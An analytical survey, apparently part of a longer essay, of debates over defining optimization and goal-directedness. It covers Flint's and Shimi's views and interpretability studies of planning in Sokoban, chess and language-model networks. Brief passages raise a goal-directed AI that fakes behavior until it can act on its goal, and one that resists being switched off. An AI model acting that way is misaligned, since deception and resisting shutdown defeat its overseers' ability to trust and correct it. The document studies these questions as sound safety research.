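This repair gives Filan part of what he wanted. Consider the cleaning robot that might cover its own camera. What the robot and the room tend toward when a loose cloth is within reach is a fact about the code and the room, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But to find it, the programmer has to simulate the robot in many rooms or prove something about all of them. A little algebra is enough for the one-variable square-root program, but Flint gives no equivalent method for a trained network.

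### Objections to the definition

A ball in a valley seems a much weaker example of an optimizer than a chess player. One commenter pressed the point by asking whether a galaxy is optimizing for a large black hole if one appears in its middle. Flint said yes, comparing it to the ball rolling downhill, and granted that his definition was not yet a good account of agency.

The opposite complaint is that the definition leaves out some clear cases of optimization. For example, a program can find the highest point of $-(x-3)^2$ by working out the slope, $-2(x-3)$, setting it to zero and solving for $x$. It gets 3 in one step, with no estimate that improves over time, and if someone overwrites the answer with 7, nothing corrects it. Flint found the case fascinating but asked why requiring time should count against a definition. The commenter answered that the mathematical statement of an optimization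 problem doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if solving one had to. This seems a fair objection to using Flint's definition for algorithms. The example also fits poorly with the definition by internal search, because solving an equation isn't searching through options.

A later review under *The ground of optimization* argues that the idea isn't especially new. Flint acknowledges that an optimizing system is very close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor, a set of states that the system approaches from many starting points. The reviewer adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a system pushed to another point in the attractor's basin (the starting points that lead to it) will by definition still reach the target. The reviewer's more serious objection is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds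 toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, while a ball can only roll down the valley it is in. Unless the definition requires learning, the reviewer argues, a theory of "optimization risks" would have to cover pandemics (because bacteria optimize for infection) and runaway global warming, which require quite different solutions from AI.

This is a good objection to treating Flint's concept as a theory of AI risk, but a weaker one to the concept itself, because Flint says that optimizing systems are a wider class than goal-directed agents. The reviewer complains that Flint never explains the difference, and that his example of an optimizing system that is not an agent is a tree, when he needed an AI.

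Other commenters doubted that two observers would agree on how strongly a system optimizes. A program that keeps setting a variable to zero has a single target, and giving the variable more digits can make its basin arbitrarily large. The size of a disturbance is just as hard to measure, since flicking a switch is a tiny physical change that can turn a powerful AI into an inert machine. The commenter who raised this problem thought that one can't measure disturbances sensibly without already knowing which part does the optimizing, and preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs.

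The same commenter asked about someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and therefore has no target state. A scoring rule over all states would solve this, but Flint worried that every system, even a brick, fits some scoring rule. He thought an appeal to simplicity, like Oesterheld's, might work but was "quite dicey". During the exchange, he came to think that a version with scores was possible if someone could find a measure of how tightly a system narrows its range of outcomes.

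Shah nevertheless considered the definition much better than earlier attempts, and saw an advantage in making "search" and "mesa-objective" less central. His argument for taking AI risk seriously doesn't need either concept. As AI systems become more general, people will give them more useful tasks, and the systems will withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly including an attempt to switch them off. If the target is not quite what people wanted, that is dangerous whatever the system does inside. Shah saw a real drawback in no longer being able to say what a system is *trying* to do, and Flint agreed that a purely external view reveals little about intentions.

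### Shimi's behavioral thesis

Shimi began with Shah's questions of whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed and whether it would be safer if it were less so. He argued that safety and competitiveness depend only on what a system does. If two systems would do the same thing in every possible environment, they are equally safe, so they should count as equally goal-directed, even if one is an enormous lookup table and the other contains a little person who thinks. By this standard, the route planner and the printed table of its answers are equally goal-directed, contrary to the 2019 definition.

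Shimi still thought a system's internals were useful. Nobody can observe what a system would do in every environment, and the source code is often all there is to go on, so researchers can use it to help *compute* how goal-directed a system is. But he thought it was a mistake, one he had made himself, to look for the definition of goal-directedness there by searching a program for its goals.

The weak step is from "safety depends only on behavior" to "goal-directedness depends only on behavior". One commenter objected that goals cause behavior, and behavior then determines how safe a system is, but this doesn't require us to define the cause by its effects. Similarly, a doctor might need only a patient's temperature to decide whether he is fit to travel, but wouldn't define malaria as a temperature. Another commenter used anger as an example. Knowing that someone is angry helps to predict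 a punch, but two equally angry people may act differently if one is tired and goes to bed, and a third person may only be pretending to be angry. Shimi replied that if real and pretended anger led to the same acts in all circumstances, the difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to predict punches. On reflection, he agreed that his original argument probably failed, but he kept the intuition behind it, that systems with identical behavior should be judged the same way.

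The discussion of AlphaGo, the Go program, tested that intuition on a real system. The full program searches many possible continuations of a game and picks moves that do well in a lot of them. Its value network, which judges positions, still plays very good Go without the search. A commenter argued that it would be hard to tell from their games that the two were thinking differently, but that knowing this is very useful for predicting how each will play in positions nobody has seen. This is convincing as advice about prediction, but it doesn't refute Shimi, because the two programs would choose different moves in some positions and so don't behave identically in his sense. The commenter also claimed that two generally intelligent systems could not behave identically without doing basically the same thinking, except in fantasies about infinite lookup tables. If so, Shimi's principle is harmless,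 but it is never needed to settle a real case.

Shimi's thesis also faces the problem that any behavior fits many goals. One commenter cited a theorem of Stuart Armstrong's to argue that choosing among those goals requires a further assumption. Shimi thought he could avoid this. After more discussion, he understood his opponents to be saying that behavior is what matters, but that extracting the relevant facts from it requires assumptions about how the system thinks. He still disagreed, but considered his own case much less settled than before.

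A year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021), Shimi called his earlier writing on the subject confused and made a more modest claim. He argued that people who worry about goal-directed AI are worried about a range of behaviors, such as resisting correction, and that nobody can yet say reliably whether a given behavior belongs in that range. Describing the range would help even those who want a structural definition, because any such definition has to pick out structures that produce those behaviors. He denied being a behaviorist, and kept the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which we ascribe beliefs and desires to a system because doing so makes sense of what it does. He also accepted that checking a system will probably require looking inside it. He would change his mind if there were evidence that nobody can make the range of behaviors precise.

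A reader of the *Redux* post asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could fake any behavior for a while. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. This answer works for the definition, which covers behavior in all situations, including those where the system stops pretending. But it doesn't help a tester who must decide before the pretense ends whether to release the system, and Shimi was not sure that anyone could detect deception by examining a system's internals either.

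### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject both approaches as ways of measuring an objective property. On the behavioral side, they mainly criticize a measure from Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well one can predict its choices by assuming it is optimizing a particular objective. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high for wanting cheese, and one that wanders at random scores low.

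If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so wandering looks the same as the best possible search. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this, because their measure gives a score of zero for any objective that the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest possible score in such a maze, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed. But zero seems right if it means that this maze provides no evidence, and the obvious remedy is to test the mouse in a maze with cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that problems of this type could easily be addressed.

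Their argument about granularity is better. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Further experiments can rule out some of these goals, but for any goal that fits the results, there is a slightly more detailed one that also fits. Langosco and colleagues faced a simple case of this when they moved the cheese away from the corner. An experimenter can only test between goals that someone has already listed.

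Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, and one of them may be bluffing, the single-agent model no longer applies. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to measure, just as a digit of π has a definite value even if no computer can ever calculate it. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that failing to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

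Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a mechanistic detector that works on one system may fail on another, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system. A mouse might look for cheese while representing only "something yellow", and an astronaut can be on the way to Venus while thinking of it as the Evening Star. These examples give good reason to doubt that a system's internals alone determine what its goal refers to. This is less of a problem for a safety researcher, because knowing that the mouse is after yellow things lets them predict how it will respond to a lemon.

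Rajcic and Søgaard support the case with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that required it to separate two clouds of random points. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't directly encode goals. The experiment doesn't justify that conclusion. A network's weights determine all of its outputs, so unless the two tasks call for much the same answers, anyone could identify the task by using the weights to compute a few outputs. The weights contained the information, but these classifiers failed to extract it. Sorting points also isn't a goal in the sense at issue, and Hubinger and colleagues would say that such a network has a purpose but no goal. The experiment also differs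 from the mechanistic study that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize, which trained its detectors on the activity inside running networks instead of on their weights.

They propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watching which patterns of behavior emerge, without first deciding what the goals are. They accept that existing measures may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of mechanisms. It proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has machinery that stores and stabilizes a goal or only appears to have a goal.

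Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score for goal-directedness depends on which goals and environments the researcher considers. Speed also depends on what we choose to measure it against, but two people who make the same choice will get the same speed. Filan's programmer could accept a test of that sort if the list of goals included the one the controller actually had.

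## What divides the two views, and the evidence from trained networks

If every system that reliably pursued a goal also ran an internal search, definitions by behavior and by mechanism would cover the same systems, and the choice between them would hardly matter. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), a blog post from research that Hubinger mentored, conjectures that something like this is true. Other researchers have looked inside trained networks for the search that the 2019 definition requires and have found at least part of it.

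### When behavior is a guide to mechanism

The post starts from an analogy with finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, change state after each symbol, and then accept or reject the string. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any series of choices ends in acceptance. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings but may need exponentially more states. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states to recognize strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A deterministic one needs 1,024, because its state has to record the last ten symbols.

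Whether a machine is nondeterministic therefore can't depend on which strings it accepts. The post calls a machine *behaviorally* nondeterministic if its behavior is simpler to describe that way, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is behaviorally but not mechanistically nondeterministic. Likewise, a system is behaviorally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps to predict its actions, and mechanistically goal-directed if its internals can be divided into a goal and a process that optimizes for that goal.

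The main conjecture is that behaviorally goal-directed agents will also be mechanistically goal-directed, or more specifically, that an agent that tends to achieve its goal will contain explicit optimization. The route planner and the printed table suggest why. The planner's code stays the same length when someone adds towns to the map, but the table grows with the square of the number of towns, so with enough towns only the planner is practical.

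The post attaches conditions to the conjecture, including a sufficiently complicated goal and sufficiently diverse environments. It leaves open whether a collection of heuristics could also achieve complicated goals in diverse environments. No experiment can refute the conjecture until somebody specifies how much diversity is enough. If someone found a network of heuristics that succeeded in a thousand kinds of maze, a defender could always reply that a thousand was not diverse enough.

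Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures for sufficiently competent systems, but he objected to one of the post's examples, a maze-solver that might use either good heuristics or depth-first search (following one path to a dead end, then backing up to try another). He argued that these two solvers would not behave alike in every maze, and might do so only in the mazes people used for training and testing. This narrows the disagreement, because both sides expect a difference in mechanism to show up in behavior somewhere. A developer would want to know about the difference before that happens.

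The essay *Optimisation* describes what the difference might look like by contrasting two kinds of system. In the first, predictions about how to reach an outcome guide behavior, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system. In the second, behavior survived selection because it led to the outcome, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. A predictive optimizer should still reach its goal in new circumstances if its model of the world remains accurate. Selection tends to produce traits that generalize poorly, such as the appetites that now lead people to eat too much ice cream.

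This distinction is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't settle Filan's question about the bottle cap. By a footnote's definition, a system is guided by prediction if a predicting entity crafted it, which puts the cap in the same category as the hacker. It is also unclear where trained networks belong. One commenter doubted that gradient descent is selection, because it has no population of candidates and rejects none. Another replied that it can be thought of as choosing among all the small changes it could make at each step. Either way, training could produce a system that predicts, and only examining actual networks can show whether it has.

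### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about work in progress, Garriga-Alonso (2023) presented the game as a way to test empirically for mesa-optimizers. The network uses a design called DRC, which came from DeepMind researchers in 2019. It learns by trial and error, without being given a model of the game. It solves more levels if it gets a few extra steps to process the starting position before it moves, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it. Garriga-Alonso expected to find candidate plans inside the network, along with an evaluation of each.

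Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a route sometimes changed when it turned out to be blocked.

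To check that the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity to represent the long one. In 200 levels the agent itself had to travel, and in another 200 it had to push a box. Altering activity in the final layer made the agent take the long route 98.8% of the time in the first set and push the box the long way 80.6% of the time in the second. Alterations in random directions succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

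Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. These results are strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a plan improved.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although every step reduces its reward. The circles give it time to plan. Its plan improves faster during them than at other times, and making it wait for six steps at the start removes about three quarters of the early circles. An observer who scored the agent only on the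 efficiency of its moves would give it a lower score for the time it spends planning.

However, they distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time did not track the number of positions a standard search algorithm would examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

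A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about the same network. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square generally means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

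They then read part of the planning procedure from the weights that connect the channels. Some weights extend a route by copying activity from one square to the next. Obstacles contribute negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the route until it disappears and an alternative can replace it. If there are two possible routes for one box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. By multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, the researchers enabled a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. This is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism and that it generalizes as one would expect of a planner.

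Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The network plausibly meets two clauses of the 2019 definition, since it has a space of options (the possible routes) and a process that extends, prunes and chooses among them. It less clearly meets the clause requiring an explicitly represented objective. The numbers in the path channels work somewhat like scores, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't record how long a route is, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. Short routes usually win because they connect to the target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

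The preference for short routes therefore comes from the timing of the process, whereas a route planner adds up the minutes. Hubinger's answer about the badly labeled maze program suggests a lenient reading, on which a system's objective is determined by how it uses its stored quantities. The network qualifies on that reading, but not on a stricter one that requires a stored score for each plan. The 2019 paper doesn't say which reading is right.

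This study also comes closest to what Filan wanted, because an analysis of weights applies to every input, including untried ones. But the researchers needed more than the weights to classify the network. They identified the channels by running it and watching which numbers rose before which moves, and they already knew the rules of the game and, from earlier probes, what the plans looked like. They could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered. None of the other studies of trained networks described below classified a network from its weights alone either.

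### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They used about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solves. A probe of the network's internal activity could identify, with 92% accuracy, the move the player would make after the opponent's reply, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

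They also replaced the activity on that future move's destination square with activity from a slightly different position. On average, this reduced the odds of the correct first move by the same factor as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

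In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that knowing that a network looks ahead is often not enough to predict what it will do. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. Using the same criteria for difficulty as Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was still working in the second group. A probe could often read the later winning move, and interfering with the look-ahead made the correct first move even less likely.

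Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, but the network's last layers tend to favor safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity against that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. They also checked whether training had rewarded the wrong moves, and found that the training procedure would have placed an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move in these positions. The network had apparently learned a preference that is sensible in most games but overrides its own calculation in unusual ones.

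This doesn't refute the mechanistic definition, because a network that works out a winning sacrifice and then plays a different move has still worked it out. But it weakens one reason for wanting such a definition, which was to predict what a system will do in new situations. An inspector who found the look-ahead, confirmed that it was working, and predicted the winning move would have been wrong 8,648 times. To do better, the inspector would also have to know what else in the network influences the move.

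### Planning in language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it isn't obvious that they plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before writing the second line. Changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it.

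In one of their tests, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" should follow it. Of five Qwen-3 models, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, usually got such cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the features that represented the planned word, "an" became less likely in cases a model had got right. When they made those features five times as strong, "an" became more likely in cases a model had got wrong. In rhyming couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

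Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can detect information at a position where the model makes little use of it. In the largest models they tested from three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break after the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because these models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

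None of this meets the 2019 definition. A model that represents "rabbit" and works toward it has a target, but these experiments don't show it generating several possible endings and scoring them. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports something closer to search. It compares five kinds of model, including two that reason through a series of internal states instead of written steps. These two learned a search procedure that generalized well, though they were never shown how to solve the problems step by step. Interventions in one of them showed that each state carried intermediate results that the next state reused and transformed. This may satisfy the definition's search clause, but a model that searches for the answer to a set problem resembles Skalse's linear-program solver, which has no objective about the outside world.

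*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence. It assesses what agents do and uses probes to recover where an agent believes it is, where it believes the goal is, and which actions it plans to take. The researchers can then judge whether its actions make sense given its beliefs. This partly answers the case of Alice and the button that destroys paintings, since an observer who could read her beliefs would not take her for a vandal. The answer is only partial because Alice's observer, unlike the researchers, does not know in advance which beliefs to look for.

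### What a definition is for

The two verdicts on the Sokoban network differ partly because the second study found a mechanism that the first had missed, and partly because the studies used different criteria. The first required a value for each plan, while the second required a goal that the network pursues through internal reasoning. Neither criterion is mistaken, so anyone asking whether the network is an optimizer has to say what they want the answer for.

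Some participants in the discussion of Shimi's behavioral thesis had pressed this point. One advised Shimi to set aside the word "definition", because people describe goal-directedness both by behavior and by cognition, and these are different levels of description of the same pattern. Another advised him to collect many examples and uses before working out what they have in common. If he needed a concept for only one or two problems, it would not have to be general, but it might need another name.

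This second commenter thought the most important use of a theory of goals was to explain what it is for a person to want something, which has to be understood before anyone can ask whether an AI does what people want. Shimi agreed that a theory should cover humans but expected to learn more by starting with simpler systems. He hoped at best for a partial ordering by goal-directedness, in which some pairs of systems could not be ranked.

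Filan did start from a use, a programmer's decision about whether to run a controller. In a later review of his own post, he still endorsed it and said it expressed a view that shapes his research, that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He thought the post's main contribution was to ask what definition of optimization would avoid the counterexamples and ideally refer to a system's mechanism. As far as he knew, nobody had produced one. He therefore thought that the post had not started a fruitful public conversation, and that its value, if any, lay in changing how other people thought about optimization.

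A more generous comment in the same thread called the bottle cap a clear example of why one might care about a system's internals as well as its behavior, and credited it with helping to motivate that framing in the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization". Filan's verdict is fair if the post is judged by whether it gave a definition that his programmer could apply. It seems too harsh as a judgment of the post's influence, because Garriga-Alonso and his colleagues began their Sokoban work as a test for the mesa-optimizers that the 2019 paper had described.

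According to *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, no formal definition has won acceptance since. The page lists the bottle cap as a difficult case because adding a cap is a small change that greatly reduces the number of places the water can go, yet it doesn't seem to add an optimizer. Dovetail tends to accept, however, that attractors represent optimizers, as Flint does with the ball in the valley, though it expects agents to be the more interesting class.

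Another difficulty the page raises is that in an ergodic system, where every path eventually spreads out over the possible states, nothing stays in a small target set forever. For example, builders finish a house, but it eventually falls down. Optimization may therefore have to be a temporary property of a system's path.

Dovetail also distinguishes defining optimization from detecting it in practice. A formal definition could settle in principle whether a system is optimizing without giving anyone a practical way to find out. The group therefore also wants methods, possibly based on approximations or assumptions, that could estimate how strong and robust the optimization is and what it is aimed at. Shimi had similarly separated defining goal-directedness from computing it, whereas Filan hoped that one definition would serve both purposes.

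Ma and Rui's experiment shows why it helps to separate what counts as a plan from how to detect one. They counted something at the line break as a plan only if it affected the rhyme, so they could recognize that a successful probe was not enough to show that the Qwen and Llama models had a working plan there.
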